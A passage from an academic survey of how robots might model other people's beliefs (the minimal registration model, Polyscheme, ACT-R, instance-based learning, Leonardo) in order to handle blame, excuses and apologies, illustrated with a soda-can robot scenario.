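Many excuses depend on beliefs that don't show in a person's expression. If the operator in the soda-can room drives the robot into the red tower, she may look equally calm whether she is ignoring the owner's rights or sincerely believes that he gave her the tower. The robot can ask her, but it needs a record of her beliefs to use the answer. Isern-Mas and Gomila themselves include keeping track of what others know in their list of necessary abilities. Their account therefore supports making a robot responsive to expressions, but it gives little reason to leave beliefs out of the robot's model of other people.

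The owner of the red tower isn't in the room, so the robot can't respond to his expression. In *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) make a similar point against critics who call mindreading a spectator's activity. They accept that many social abilities don't require mindreading, but point out that people also do it when they are alone, for instance when they lie in the dark wondering why a friend hasn't called.

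### A minimal model

A designer who wants the robot to track some beliefs with little computation could borrow an idea from psychology. In *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-like States?*, Apperly and Butterfill (2009) propose that people have a fast, limited way of tracking what others have seen, alongside slower and more flexible reasoning about beliefs. They argue that social life makes conflicting demands. People have to react to each other within moments in a game or a conversation, but in a courtroom they may need to consider any belief a person could have.

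Apperly and Butterfill base the proposal on research about numbers. Fourteen-month-olds who see two objects go into a box tend to search it twice, and if they see three, they tend to search three times, but if they see four, they tend to search only once. Adults who have to judge too quickly to count also become imprecise beyond three or four items. Nothing about the number four explains this, so it seems to come from a mechanism that infants and adults share. Apperly and Butterfill call a weakness that points to a particular mechanism a signature limit, and they expect fast mindreading to have one too.

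The minimal model replaces belief with a simpler relation called registration, which they build up in steps:

1. Each agent has a field, which is a region of space around the agent.
2. An agent encounters an object at a place when the object is there and within the agent's field. The designer can refine this to come closer to seeing, for example by leaving out silent objects behind a screen, but the definition must not mention anything mental.
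3. An agent registers an object at a place if the agent has encountered it there and has not since encountered it anywhere else.
4. When the agent tries to act on the object, the agent goes to the place where he or she registers it.

In the false-belief test, Sally encounters the toy in the basket and then leaves. She doesn't encounter it in the box, so she still registers it in the basket. The observer can then apply the fourth step to predict that she will mistakenly look in the basket, without using the concept of belief.

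The rule that people look for things where they last saw them gives the same prediction. However, a registration also records the situation from Sally's point of view, and that record can be wrong. A robot could use it to decide that Sally needs to be told about the box. Apperly and Butterfill note that a rule linking one behaviour to another produces no such record. Such a rule therefore couldn't explain why people sometimes confuse another person's view of a scene with their own.

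Registration takes little computation because it relates people to objects and their properties, not to whole propositions, and because registrations don't combine in open-ended ways. These limits also restrict what it can represent. An observer who uses it can't represent someone's belief that there is no red tower in the room, because there is no object for that person to register. Registration may also fail with combinations of properties, covering large melons and yellow melons but not large yellow melons.

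The minimal model's most important limit concerns mistaken identity. Suppose you know that Clark Kent is Superman, and that Lois Lane knows Superman can fly. Westra points out that the model could never predict her surprise at seeing Clark Kent fly. There is only one man for her to register, and the model cannot record that she thinks of him as two people.

The same limit affects the excuse "I took it for the green one". If someone repaints the tower while the operator is out, a model that records the colours she has seen can predict that she will go by the old colour. But if she looks straight at the red tower in bad light and takes it for the green one, she has still encountered the red tower. The model therefore represents her as registering the red tower where it stands, and cannot represent the mistake she gives as her excuse.

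### Evidence for the minimal model

*From Two Systems to a Multi-Systems Architecture for Mindreading*, by Christensen and Michael, describes an early sign that people might track beliefs in more than one way. Wendy Clements and Josef Perner told a false-belief story to children between 35 months and four and a half years old. When the character came back, 90 per cent of the children looked first at the place where she wrongly thought the object was, but only 45 per cent named that place when asked where she would search. This would make sense if a fast system guided their eyes and a slower one guided their answers.

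The signature limit gives a stricter test, because a fast system that uses registration should fail in particular ways. In *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, Low, Apperly and colleagues review experiments that test for such failures. In one, adults saw a picture of an avatar in a room with dots on the walls and had to say how many dots they themselves could see. They were slower and made more mistakes when the avatar could see fewer dots than they could. According to Apperly and Butterfill, this happened even when participants judged only their own view for 52 trials in a row and had no reason to think about the avatar's.

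The interference disappeared when the experimenters replaced the dots with a numeral lying on a table between the participant and the avatar. Participants were no slower to report a 6 when the avatar, on the other side, would see a 9. They seemed to track automatically what the avatar could see, but not how it looked to him. Psychologists call these two abilities level-1 and level-2 perspective-taking, and registration supports only level 1.

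Another experiment tested mistaken identity. Three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults watched a toy robot that was blue on one side and red on the other. An agent who liked blue saw a blue robot go from box A to box B, and then saw a red robot go back to box A. The participants had seen the robot turn round inside box B, so they knew there was only one. The agent should have thought the blue robot was still in box B and reached for it there. Four-year-olds and most adults said that he would, but all three groups looked towards box A, where the robot really was. When the agent was wrong only about an object's location, they correctly looked where he thought it was.

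Adults still looked at the wrong box in a follow-up that showed them both of the robot's colours at the start. This suggests that the earlier participants didn't make the mistake because they learned about the colours late and had to revise what they had already inferred. Toddlers showed a similar pattern when they helped an adult who was struggling to open a box. They took her false belief into account if somebody had moved a toy while she was away, but not if somebody had turned it from a rabbit into a carrot.

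### Criticisms and failed replications

Peter Carruthers, whose objections Westra reports, thinks the numeral experiment tests mental rotation. Participants had to rotate a 6 in their minds to work out how it looked from across the table, which takes effort whether or not anybody is sitting there. He also thinks they had little reason to make that effort for an avatar.

Later experiments support the point about motivation. Fruzsina Elekes and colleagues replaced the avatar with a real partner and asked participants to check whether a number on a flat screen matched one they heard. Participants slowed down for numerals that the partner saw differently, such as 6 and 9, but not for 0 and 8. This happened only if they believed that the partner was checking numbers too, rather than colours. In a similar study by Andrew Surtees and colleagues, where partners took turns, the partner's task made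 no difference, but participants who went first in a separate block didn't slow down. Westra suggests that people who had a reason to care about their partner's view worked out a shortcut, such as "if I see 6, he sees 9", and then retrieved it from memory.

Westra also disputes that level-1 perspective-taking runs independently of what the observer knows. When people see a face turn to one side, they normally notice things on that side faster. Christoph Teufel and colleagues let participants handle goggles with either clear or opaque lenses before showing them a face wearing goggles that looked the same. Only those who had handled the clear pair showed the usual effect of the head turn. The pictures were identical, so the difference must have come from what participants knew about the goggles. A robot whose perspective-taking module received only positions and angles would wrongly assume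 that a blindfolded man could see what was in front of him, and would blame him for knocking it over.

Defenders of the two-systems account can reply that knowledge affects only whose perspective people attend to, not the mechanism that then calculates what that person sees. Westra answers that choosing whose perspective to follow is already part of perspective-taking.

Christensen and Michael agree that several systems contribute to mindreading, and that infants probably don't represent beliefs as adults do. But they argue that these systems share a good deal of information. In one experiment, 18-month-olds watched somebody tell a character that her doll had been moved, and they no longer expected her to go to the original box. If the speaker said only that she liked the doll, they still expected her to go there. Registration as defined above would give the wrong prediction in the first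 case, because the character never encountered the doll in its new place. A designer could add a rule that being told counts as an encounter, but the robot would then have to understand what was said and whether the listener believed it.

Some of the experimental evidence has also become less secure. Westra reports that when adults watched false-belief videos, even a light memory task stopped them looking where the character would wrongly search. In 2018 Louisa Kulke, Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues reported a large attempt to replicate four well-known experiments that measure where people look before a character acts, and only one replicated reliably. Failures like these weaken the two-systems account and the rival claim that infants already understand belief, since both rely on evidence about where people look.

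The failures matter less to an engineer than to a psychologist. Registration could be useful in a robot even if no infant has ever used it, as long as it predicts well enough where people will go. But a designer can't take infants' apparent success with such a simple model as proof that it is enough for everyday dealings with people.

### Full propositional attitudes

Apperly and Butterfill give an example of what the minimal model leaves out. A woman reaches for the salt because she sees white grains, believes they are sugar and wants to sweeten her pie. To explain this, an observer has to understand how her perception, belief, desire and intention worked together, and almost any fact might bear on which explanation is best. The explanation should also make her action look reasonable from her point of view, and the observer has to be able to handle any content that a sentence can express.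 Apperly and Butterfill think these requirements explain why reasoning about beliefs is slow and uses memory and attention.

Computing power alone may not be enough for a robot to reason well about beliefs. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill argue that having the concept of belief doesn't determine which belief to attribute. In their version of the false-belief test, Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard and his mother moves it to a green one. The standard answer is that he will look in the blue one. But he might know that his mother likes to keep food in the green one, or have agreed with her that she would move it. People ignore these possibilities because they know how such stories work, and real situations rarely offer that kind of guidance.

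More observation won't remove the problem entirely. If Maxi goes to the blue cupboard, he may believe that the chocolate is there, or that it is there every day except Thursdays. Any finite set of observations fits countless beliefs like these, so the observer has to rely on background assumptions to choose among them. People are also not fully rational. If Maxi's choices contradict one another, the observer can't work out by logic alone which of them shows what he wants and which was a mistake.

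Apperly and colleagues propose that people find an answer in three stages, which can repeat as each result feeds back into the search:

- **Partition.** Firm rules exclude most of the possibilities. Anna Karenina, a character in nineteenth-century Russia, can't have opinions about smartphones.
- **Generation.** A few plausible candidates come to mind. Which ones they are depends on the situation and on the person's past dealings with others, which have led people in the same group to think of similar things.
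- **Selection.** The person picks the most appropriate candidate, given what else they know and what others would find reasonable.

They compare this to choosing a present. Bruno has to organise a fiftieth-birthday gift for Tulip, the head of his department, and thinks of a few ideas. He is confident that she would most enjoy a wine-tasting class, but it would draw attention to her liking for alcohol in an office where some colleagues don't drink. He chooses opera tickets because she is happy for everyone to know she likes opera. People don't always select the most likely candidate.

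A study by Elaine Yeung shows how much context can affect people's judgments of what someone else is thinking or feeling. She showed people aged 18 to 25 a picture of a man with his daughter and asked what he was thinking or feeling, with twenty people in each condition. Without background, 60 per cent chose "he is focused on what she is saying", and 20 per cent chose "he is worried about the news he is about to pass on". When Yeung added that he had invited his daughter out to tell her he was divorcing her mother, 80 per cent chose the worried interpretation. Adults aged 53 to 60 who were given no background more often thought he was annoyed by his daughter's attitude. The two age groups probably share the same concepts of worry and annoyance but apply them differently.

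Apperly and colleagues conclude that good mindreading, in practice, means reaching the interpretation that a group, including the person being interpreted, would agree on given time to discuss it. The best mindreaders can do this for people unlike themselves. In a study of 2,612 adolescents and adults, participants interpreted nine stories whose creators had decided the correct answers. Participants generally did better when they resembled a story's creator, but resemblance mattered least for the highest scorers.

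Apperly and colleagues' account is promising for robots, which don't resemble people very much. It requires only a shared history of learning what people find plausible and appropriate, whereas a robot that simulates others needs to reason as they do. Apperly and colleagues suggest that neural networks might generate the candidates and formal methods might select among them.

But agreement is a risky standard for a robot that has to blame people. If everyone in the laboratory dislikes the operator, they may agree that she knocked down the red tower out of spite, although she believed it was hers. Including her in the discussion helps only if the others listen to her. Apperly and colleagues say they are describing how people judge mindreading in practice, and leave open what makes an attribution true. They also warn that assumptions that work well for prediction may work less well for assigning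 blame. The robot should therefore keep her own explanation among the candidates, even when most people find it implausible, and look for evidence that would decide between them.

### Which acts each design can support

The table applies the three designs to the acts discussed earlier, assuming that the robot with full attitudes also has a record of claims.

| | No stored model | Minimal model | Full propositional attitudes |
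|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Notice a protest and back away | Warn someone who hasn't seen the tower | Judge whether she understands the owner's claim and means to ignore it |
| Blame | React to visible hostility | Spare someone who never encountered the tower | Distinguish spite from a mistake about who owns it |
| Excuse | Show regret and respond to the other person's mood | Allow for an object that moved while someone was away | Deal with "I took it for the green one" |
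| Apology | Keep showing regret until the owner calms down | Check whether he has encountered the fallen tower | Fit the words to what he thinks the robot did and why |
| Promise | Respond to his pleasure or doubt as it speaks | Track whether he has encountered the rebuilt tower | Represent what he thinks the robot intends to do |

The minimal model is weakest on excuses, apologies and promises, because they require the robot to represent what the other person believes about the robot's own beliefs or intentions. As Apperly and Butterfill define it, registration relates a person to an object and a place, so one person can't register what another registers. A robot with only this model could still say sorry at the right moment, but it couldn't tell whether the owner had understood the words as an admission of fault.

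A designer can combine the three approaches. When a man shouts "get off my foot", the robot should move as soon as it hears him, without first working out what he believes. It can track registrations in the background, which will usually be enough to avoid the next collision. If he then complains that it trod on him deliberately, it needs to consider what he thinks it knew, and it can take longer to do this because it has already moved off his foot.

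## Mindreading in cognitive architectures and robots

Researchers have built working versions of some of these designs, most often by simulation, which lets a cognitive architecture reuse its existing memories and processes. But the programmer has to specify how the program selects which of its own beliefs to set aside when it simulates someone else, a detail that philosophers can leave vague.

### A false-belief episode in Polyscheme

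Nicholas Cassimatis designed Polyscheme, a cognitive architecture whose modules are called specialists. One specialist applies rules, another keeps track of when things are seen, and others deal with matters such as space, categories and identity. They all focus on the same statement at the same time and pool their evidence for and against it. Each statement includes a time and a world. The world called R is the real one as Polyscheme perceives it, and the specialists can reason about imaginary worlds in the same way.

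Paul Bello, who has also worked with Selmer Bringsjord on how machines could make moral judgements, used these worlds to represent minds. In *Developmental Accounts of Theory-of-Mind Acquisition*, Bello and Cassimatis (2006) link a person to a world with a relation called MindOf. When Polyscheme creates an ordinary imaginary world, everything certain in R is also certain there. In a world that represents someone's mind, those facts are only likely, so the program can replace some of them without contradicting itself.

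Their version of the false-belief test involves a woman called Susan and a cookie. To keep the program simple, she wears a blindfold instead of leaving the room. The episode runs as follows:

1. At time 1, Susan and the program both know that the cookie is in the first place.
2. Susan puts on the blindfold at time 2. The program has a rule that blindfolded people cannot perceive where things are.
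3. At time 4, the cookie moves to the second place. The program sees this and records the new location as certain in R.
4. Susan takes off the blindfold at time 6. The program creates a world for her mind and copies its own beliefs into it as likely.
5. Normally, perceiving an object at a place leads to knowing that it is there. The program blocks this step for Susan at time 4, so the new location never becomes certain in her world.
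6. Another rule holds that objects tend to stay where they are. The program therefore falls back on the last location Susan knew about.
7. A final rule predicts that people who want an object will search where it is in their own world. Susan wants the cookie, so the program predicts that she will search the first place.

The program gets this right partly because its input lists nothing for Susan to perceive when she takes off the blindfold. Bello and Cassimatis removed the cookie jars as an unnecessary complication, so a real Susan would see the cookie immediately. A robot in a real room would have to work out what she could see at every step.

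Bello and Cassimatis conclude from the program's success that passing the false-belief test doesn't require representing beliefs explicitly. Susan's world contains a cookie in a different place, but nothing in it is labelled as a belief, whereas Leslie's structure has a separate slot for the attitude "believes". The program still ties a whole state of affairs to a person and lets it differ from reality, which is most of what a moral agent needs to recognise an honest mistake.

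They also wrote a simpler program to show how little some other tests require. In an experiment by Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman, Susan has seen a marker on the kitchen table but not a second one on a shelf in the living room. Children have to say where she will look for a marker. A single rule, that people search for things where they have seen them, gives the right answer without a world for Susan's mind. A robot could therefore pass this test without being able to represent false beliefs.

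### Learning when to override

Bello and Cassimatis explained the difference between three- and four-year-olds by a change in their rules and by a new use for imaginary worlds. A year later, in *Attention and Association Explain the Emergence of Reasoning About False Beliefs*, Bello, Bignoli and Cassimatis used the same architecture but proposed instead that three-year-olds already have all the knowledge they need and attend to the wrong part of it.

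In this second model, Polyscheme identifies Sue as an agent and simulates a world in which it is identical to her. Its own beliefs carry over, slightly weakened. The program records which agent each line of sight belongs to, but it doesn't tie facts about the cookie's location to any agent, so it doesn't have to store a separate copy of them for each one. When the cookie moves from jar A to jar B while Sue is outside, the program's line of sight points to jar B, while the last one recorded for Sue points to jar A. These two facts conflict in the simulated world because the program and Sue are the same agent there.

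On this account, a young child relies on its own line of sight and answers "jar B". After enough bad predictions, the program learns that mismatched lines of sight often lead to errors. It then shifts its attention to the line of sight labeled with Sue's name and works out again that the cookie is in jar A. Bello and colleagues present this as an answer to a weakness in simulation theory. They argue that it is unsatisfying to assert that a child imagines being the character in the story and somehow knows that the chocolate is still on the counter.

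The two models reach the same correct answer by different processes, so children's correct answers can't show which process they use. Neither paper numerically compares its model's mistakes with children's. The second model is more useful to a robot's designer because it learns when to override, but it can learn only if it gets feedback that it was wrong. A robot that wrongly blames someone may never get this feedback, especially if the person sees no point in arguing with it.

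### When someone else's belief affects one's own action

A program that holds another person's beliefs in the same form as its own could end up acting on them, and people may do this too. In *Shared Representations of Belief and Their Effects on Action Selection*, Bello (2011) models experiments by Ágnes Kovács and colleagues in which adults and a character watched a ball roll behind a screen. In some trials the ball moved while the character was away, so the character had a false belief about where it was. The screen then came down, and participants had to press a key when they saw the ball.

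Although the character's beliefs were irrelevant to the task, participants were about as fast when only the character believed the ball was behind the screen as when they believed it themselves. The result was the same when a pile of boxes appeared at the end instead of the character. When the boxes replaced the character throughout, participants were faster only if they themselves believed the ball was there.

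Bello's model reproduces this with rules for action that don't specify whose world their conditions must hold in. For example, a rule might have the program press the key if the ball is behind the screen. The program then presses the key if the ball is there in either its own world or the character's. Otherwise, it waits until the screen is fully down.

Bello compared the number of computing cycles the model used with rough estimates of people's reaction times. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.94, but it was calculated from only four pairs of numbers, one for each condition. The reported p-value of 0.031 matches a one-tailed test, while a two-tailed test would give about 0.06. In the second experiment, the correlation fell to 0.69, which isn't statistically significant. Bello writes that the model needed fewer cycles in the third experiment because it had no other mind to simulate,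 but the counts he gives are higher than in the second. The count is also low in a condition where the participant knows the ball has gone and high in one where the participant knows it is there, so these two counts may have been swapped. The model shows that shared rules could produce the effect, but these figures add little support.

This feature would be dangerous in the soda-can robot. Suppose the robot has a rule that it may drive forward if the tower ahead is green. It sees that the tower is red, but the operator thinks it is green. If her belief can satisfy the rule, the robot will knock over a tower it knows is red. Bello accepts that acting on others' false beliefs is unhelpful in at least some social situations. He suggests that it is useful in conversation, where a speaker chooses what to say next on the assumption that the listener has believed what came before. A robot's designer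 could let the rules for speaking use the listener's beliefs and limit the rules for moving to the robot's own.

### Reading one's own mind

An agent that offers an excuse has to report on its own mind, often as it was some time ago. In *Introspection and Mindreading as Mental Simulation*, Bello and Guarini (2010) propose that Polyscheme could do this with the machinery it uses for other people. To read another person's mind, it would go through five steps:

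1. Classify the other as an agent.
2. Create an imaginary world in which it is identical to that agent.
3. Look for differences between itself and the agent.
4. Override its own beliefs wherever it has found a difference.
5. Continue reasoning in that world and predict what the agent will do.

To introspect, Polyscheme would simulate a world in which it is identical to itself. It would find no differences that required overriding its beliefs, so they would carry over at full strength. Bello and Guarini argue that this explains why people feel more certain about their own current thoughts than about anyone else's, and find them easier to report.

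Remembering a past state of mind falls somewhere in between, because one's past self may have believed different things. Polyscheme would treat its past self much as it treats another person, overriding whatever has changed. If the soda-can robot has knocked down the red tower, it could simulate itself a minute ago, override its present knowledge of the tower's colour, and conclude that it had mistaken the tower for the green one, which would give it an honest excuse.

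Under this proposal, Polyscheme can also make honest mistakes about itself, because it has access to its beliefs but not necessarily to the processes that produced them. It might explain its own conduct wrongly, as people do in some psychological experiments. Unlike a person, a robot can be built to keep a log of its sensor readings and of which rule moved its wheels. For an agent that has to answer for its actions, checking the log seems safer than simulating its past self.

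Bello and Guarini describe their account as a sketch and report no runs of the program in the paper. The designer would also have to connect Polyscheme's "self" symbol to the robot's own wheels and voice, as with any variable of that name.

### ACT-R and children's development

ACT-R, another cognitive architecture, places tighter limits on its models because its designers want it to reproduce human memory and human errors. It stores facts as "chunks" and skills as "productions", which are rules that fire when their conditions match the contents of the model's working memory. Each chunk has an activation level that depends on how recently and how often the model has used it. The model retrieves chunks with low activation more slowly and may fail to retrieve them at all.

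In *A Cognitive Model of Theory of Mind*, Hiatt and Trafton use ACT-R to combine several theories of how children learn to mindread. Their model observes Sally and Anne in a simulated world and records what happens and who sees it. When asked where Sally thinks the marble is, the model first retrieves the real location, which has the highest activation. If it has learned enough, it then checks whether Sally knows about that location. Since she doesn't, it chooses the most active location that it has recorded her seeing.

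The young model hasn't learned to check, so it answers with the real location, receives a punishment and starts trying other productions. Hiatt and Trafton also assume that the ability to choose between beliefs matures with age. They represent this as the probability that the relevant productions will be available, which rises from 0.5 at the age of two to 0.8 at about 44 months and 0.95 at 68 months. A younger model may therefore try the right method and still fail, which makes it less likely to try that method next time.

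They use simulation only for a harder task, in which a kitten takes the place of the marble. Sally wants to put some fish under the box that doesn't have the kitten under it, so that the kitten won't eat the fish and get sick. She doesn't know that the kitten has moved, so she will put the fish under the box where it now is. The model works out her belief, then runs a copy of its own decision-making with that belief and her goal to predict which box she will pick.

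Hiatt and Trafton compare the model with a large analysis of false-belief experiments by Wellman and colleagues. In that analysis, a regression on age alone explained 39 per cent of the variation in children's success. The same kind of regression explained 51 per cent of the variation in the model's answers, which Hiatt and Trafton count in its favour. But the comparison only shows that age predicts the model's answers better than it predicts children's. A less noisy model would score even higher without being any more like a child. The model's improvement curve does look similar to the children's, but Hiatt and Trafton chose how many learning trials count as a year of experience after comparing their results with Wellman's.

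The model's results for the kitten task also depend on numbers that Hiatt and Trafton chose. In an experiment by Leslie and colleagues, 25 per cent of children aged about four and three-quarters correctly said where Sally would try to put the fish, but 71 per cent did so when asked where she would *first* try to put it. In the model, the probability of being able to simulate is the smaller of 1 and *p*/*s*, where *p* grows with age and *s* is the size of the simulation. Hiatt and Trafton set *p* to 1 at 56 months, and *s* to 1 for the easier question, with "first", and 3 for the harder one, without it. The model can then always simulate for the easier question, but only a third of the time for the harder one. They acknowledge that the value of 3 is ad hoc and that other settings might fit as well.

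The model's record of who saw what may be its most useful part for a robot. Hiatt and Trafton later extended the model to second-order attribution, which excuses and apologies require.

### ACT-R on a robot

The same group at the US Naval Research Laboratory put ACT-R on a physical robot. In an early version by Kennedy and Trafton (2007), the robot has to predict what its human teammate will do when an alarm sounds. It runs its own knowledge of how to deal with alarms as a separate model and treats the result as the teammate's decision.

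*"Like-Me" Simulation as an Effective and Cognitively Plausible Basis for Social Robotics* (Kennedy, Bugajska and colleagues, 2009) describes the general method. Let *S* be the robot's usual strategy and *c* its current situation, so that *S*(*c*) is what it would do if it ignored the other person. The robot imagines a situation *c*\* in which it has swapped places with that person. *S*(*c*\*) is its prediction of the person's action, and a second strategy uses *c* and *S*(*c*\*) to choose the robot's action. The robot's productions run unmodified in the imagined situation.

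Kennedy and colleagues first tested the method on perspective-taking. A person faced north, south, east or west with a box nearby, and the robot had to determine whether the box was to the person's left, to their right, in front of them or behind them. The robot worked out the answer by simulating itself in the person's place, and it solved these problems reliably. ACT-R also estimated that people would take 5.5 seconds to solve such a problem by simulation, 3.8 seconds by recalling an earlier solution, and 2.3 seconds once practice had turned the solution into a production rule.

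These times fell within the range of uncertainty around the averages for people aged 7–8, 12–13 and 18–22 on a similar task. Kennedy and colleagues take this as evidence that people simulate at first and later rely on memory and habit. Three averages are weak evidence for this, especially because a faster strategy would produce times closer to an older group's whatever method the participants used.

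Swapping places works well for left and right because the robot and the person share the same geometry. It works less well when the robot and the person know different things or the person makes mistakes. Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues point out in *ACT-R/E* that many designs for human-robot teams treat people as perfect agents, although people get tired and forget things. ACT-R's model of memory could help. A robot that knows how long ago the operator last heard about the red tower's owner can estimate whether she still remembers him, and may remind her before accusing her of wrongdoing.

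In *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind*, Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton gave a robot a way to explain a teammate's unexpected behaviour. The robot runs several hypothetical models of the teammate. Some vary what the teammate knows or believes, and others vary the path the teammate takes with the same knowledge. The robot then picks the model that best explains the action. This resembles Briggs's suggestion that a robot should weigh ignorance against ill intent before deciding how to respond to a forbidden order.

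In an experiment, Hiatt and colleagues compared this robot with two others. When a teammate did something unexpected, one said nothing and the other only pointed out how the teammate's action differed from what it had expected. People saw the simulating robot as the more natural and more intelligent teammate, which is encouraging for the acceptance of such robots. But a fluent, wrong explanation might also impress people, so a robot that assigns blame needs a separate test of how often it identifies the true cause.

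### Predicting from stored instances

A robot can also learn about someone from that person's past behaviour, without assuming that the person wants the same things as the robot. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) built an observer that learns this way, using instance-based learning, a theory of how people decide from experience. The theory's account of memory comes from ACT-R. Each stored instance consists of a situation, an action and an outcome.

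Instances become easier to retrieve when they are recent or frequent. Leaving out the random noise, an instance's activation is

*A* = ln(*t*₁^−*d* + *t*₂^−*d* + …),

where each *t* is the number of steps since an occasion on which the instance occurred, and *d* is a rate of decay, here 0.5. An instance that occurred one step ago and four steps ago has an activation of ln(1 + 0.5), or about 0.41. One that occurred only once, nine steps ago, has an activation of about −1.10. The model converts the activations into probabilities of retrieval:

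*p*ᵢ = exp(*A*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*A*ⱼ/τ),

where τ controls how strongly the most active instances dominate. The value of an action is Σ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, the average of the remembered outcomes *x* weighted by these probabilities. The model chooses the action with the highest value.

The observer watches an agent move around an 11-by-11 grid with obstacles and four coloured objects, one of which the agent strongly prefers. It stores the agent's paths as instances, infers which object the agent prefers, and predicts what it will do on a new grid. When the observer saw full paths and the new grid was simple, it predicted the agent's first step 55 per cent of the time and its final object 60 per cent of the time. When a tempting but less valuable object lay much closer to the agent, these figures fell to 34 and 35 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four options.

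Nguyen and Gonzalez then gave the task to 198 people and found no statistically significant difference between their accuracy and the observer's. That doesn't establish that the two were equally accurate, and the people had only 20 rounds of training, whereas the observer had 500 episodes. The participants' accuracy also didn't correlate significantly with their scores on questions about false beliefs, nested beliefs and perspective-taking. The task may therefore depend more on noticing patterns of movement than on mindreading.

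In a second experiment, Nguyen and Gonzalez adapted the Sally–Anne test. The agent prefers the blue object but has to visit a star first. On some runs the objects swap places while it is on its way, and the agent notices only if the swap happens within two squares of it. The observer learns how far away each swap was and how often the agent went back to the blue object's old place. It correctly learned that agents tended to go back when they couldn't see the swap.

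The observer had more trouble predicting agents that learned differently from it. When the swap was visible, its predictions differed significantly from the behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning, but not from that of agents that used instance-based learning, as it did. Nguyen and Gonzalez point out that the instance-based agents also responded better to visible swaps, which may have made them easier to predict.

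The observer made a more revealing error about agents that moved at random. Their movements rarely brought them back to the blue object's old place, and the observer took this as a sign that they had seen the swap. A robot could make the same mistake about someone who acts erratically because she is confused or distracted. If it has learned that informed people change course, it might conclude that she knew what she was doing and blame her for it.

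### Moral decisions in LIDA

None of these programs had to make a moral decision. In 2010 Wendell Wallach, Stan Franklin and Colin Allen described how an agent might make one using LIDA, an architecture based on the theory that conscious contents are broadcast throughout the mind. One process proposes an action, and others may oppose or support it. If none opposes it within a certain time, the agent acts.

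LIDA's procedure for choosing among proposals could take other people's claims into account. For example, "the owner hasn't agreed to this" could be an objection to knocking down the red tower. But weighing an objection doesn't establish whether it is true. Before the soda-can robot could raise this objection, it would need to represent the owner, what he has agreed to and his right to refuse. That would take a mindreading subsystem, which LIDA's procedure could use but does not provide.

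### Leonardo and the ethical robot

*An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) describes an architecture that lets the humanlike robot Leonardo infer a partner's beliefs, intentions and desires from the partner's visible behavior. Leonardo has a system that turns what it sees into beliefs. To work out what a person believes, it runs the same system on only the events that the person could see. To work out what the person wants, it compares the person's movements with actions it can perform itself and the goals those actions serve.

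In one demonstration, a man put crisps in one box and biscuits in another, and someone else swapped them while he was out. When he came back and tried to open the box that used to hold the crisps, the robot Leonardo helped him get the crisps. To do this, it had to keep his false belief about the boxes separate from its own true one, and recognise that he wanted the crisps, not the contents of the box he was trying to open. A robot that just helped him open that box would have given him biscuits. The soda-can robot needs the same skill when an honest operator orders it towards the wrong tower by mistake. The demonstration shows that the design can work in a carefully arranged scene with familiar objects, but it doesn't show that the design works with strangers.

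Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield's ethical robot uses simulation to predict what will happen to a person, and does much less to model what the person thinks. They tested it with two small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for the person. The ethical robot works out where the stand-in is heading, simulates the results of several actions it could take, and scores each result for safety. When the stand-in walked towards a dangerous spot, the ethical robot left its own task and moved to intercept it.

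This could prevent some accidents without the robot attributing beliefs to anyone. But the robot would treat someone who hadn't noticed the danger the same way as someone who had noticed it and had good reason to go there anyway. The first person would probably be grateful, but the second might reasonably tell the robot to move. A programmed stand-in can't object, and it is easier to predict than a person, who might stop halfway.

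Vanderelst and Winfield later showed that small changes to the way such a robot scores outcomes could make it competitive or even aggressive. The same predictions that help a robot protect someone can help it work against that person. Better mindreading therefore makes a robot more capable, but its designer still has to make it pursue the right goals.

### Projecting one's own mind onto others

Simulation goes wrong when the simulator misses a difference between itself and the other person. Suppose the operator used to own the red tower and her business partner sold it yesterday. The robot has a record of the sale, but nobody has told her. She orders the robot to knock the tower down.

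If the robot runs on Polyscheme, it creates a world to represent her mind and copies its own beliefs into it, including the belief that the tower belongs to someone else. Overrides based on lines of sight don't correct this belief, because she can see the tower. The robot therefore represents her as knowing that the tower isn't hers and wanting it destroyed anyway. It concludes that she means to wrong the new owner, when in fact she believes she is getting rid of her own soda cans.

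Polyscheme partly addresses this problem by treating the beliefs it copies into her world as only likely, so the robot can revise them as soon as it learns that she hasn't heard about the sale. Bello's later model also checks whether both parties saw an event before adding it to the other's world. Hiatt and Trafton's model similarly records who saw what. Either method would stop the robot from assuming that she knows about a sale she didn't witness.

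However, like registration, this safeguard misses what people learn from conversation. If her partner phoned her about the sale, the robot would wrongly excuse her. A robot that assumes others share its knowledge will tend to blame people who didn't know, while one that assumes they know only what it has watched them learn will tend to excuse people who did. The second assumption seems the better starting point, as long as the robot asks her before it acts, because a false accusation is usually harder to put right than an unnecessary question.

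Differences in values are harder to detect than differences in knowledge. The robot that silently rebuilds the owner's tower, for example, simulates the owner by putting itself in his place and running its own productions, which assign value only to the state of the tower. The simulated owner is satisfied, so the robot sees no reason to apologise, but the real owner may still be angry that nobody asked him. Moving the robot's viewpoint to his position does not correct this, because the mistake is in the productions.

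Hiatt and colleagues' robot runs several hypothetical models of a teammate, which would help only if one of them included an owner who cares about being asked. The models vary what the teammate knows and which path the teammate takes, so the robot's designer would have to add differences in values. Nguyen and Gonzalez's observer does better because it infers what an agent prefers from where the agent goes. But it learned from hundreds of episodes, and a robot may need to apologise to someone it has just met.

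Supporters of these architectures can also point out that people project their own knowledge and values onto others, so a model that does the same may match human psychology more closely. This could be useful when a robot has to predict how people will misjudge it. For example, the owner may assume the robot knew that the tower was his because he knew it himself. But the same projection can lead the robot to accuse an operator wrongly, and modeling human error accurately doesn't help that operator.

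### What the systems leave out

The table compares the systems with the list of things a robot would need to represent about the person it is speaking to.

| System | What it represents about the other person | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Polyscheme | Beliefs about objects and events, and simple desires | Knowledge of norms, claimed authority, beliefs about the program itself |
| ACT-R models | Who saw what, goals, likely errors, and second-order beliefs in later work | Knowledge of norms, claimed authority |
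| Instance-based observer | Preferences, likely next step, whether a change was in view | Explicit beliefs, reasons for acting, norms, authority |
| Leonardo | Beliefs, intentions and desires | Knowledge of norms, claimed authority |
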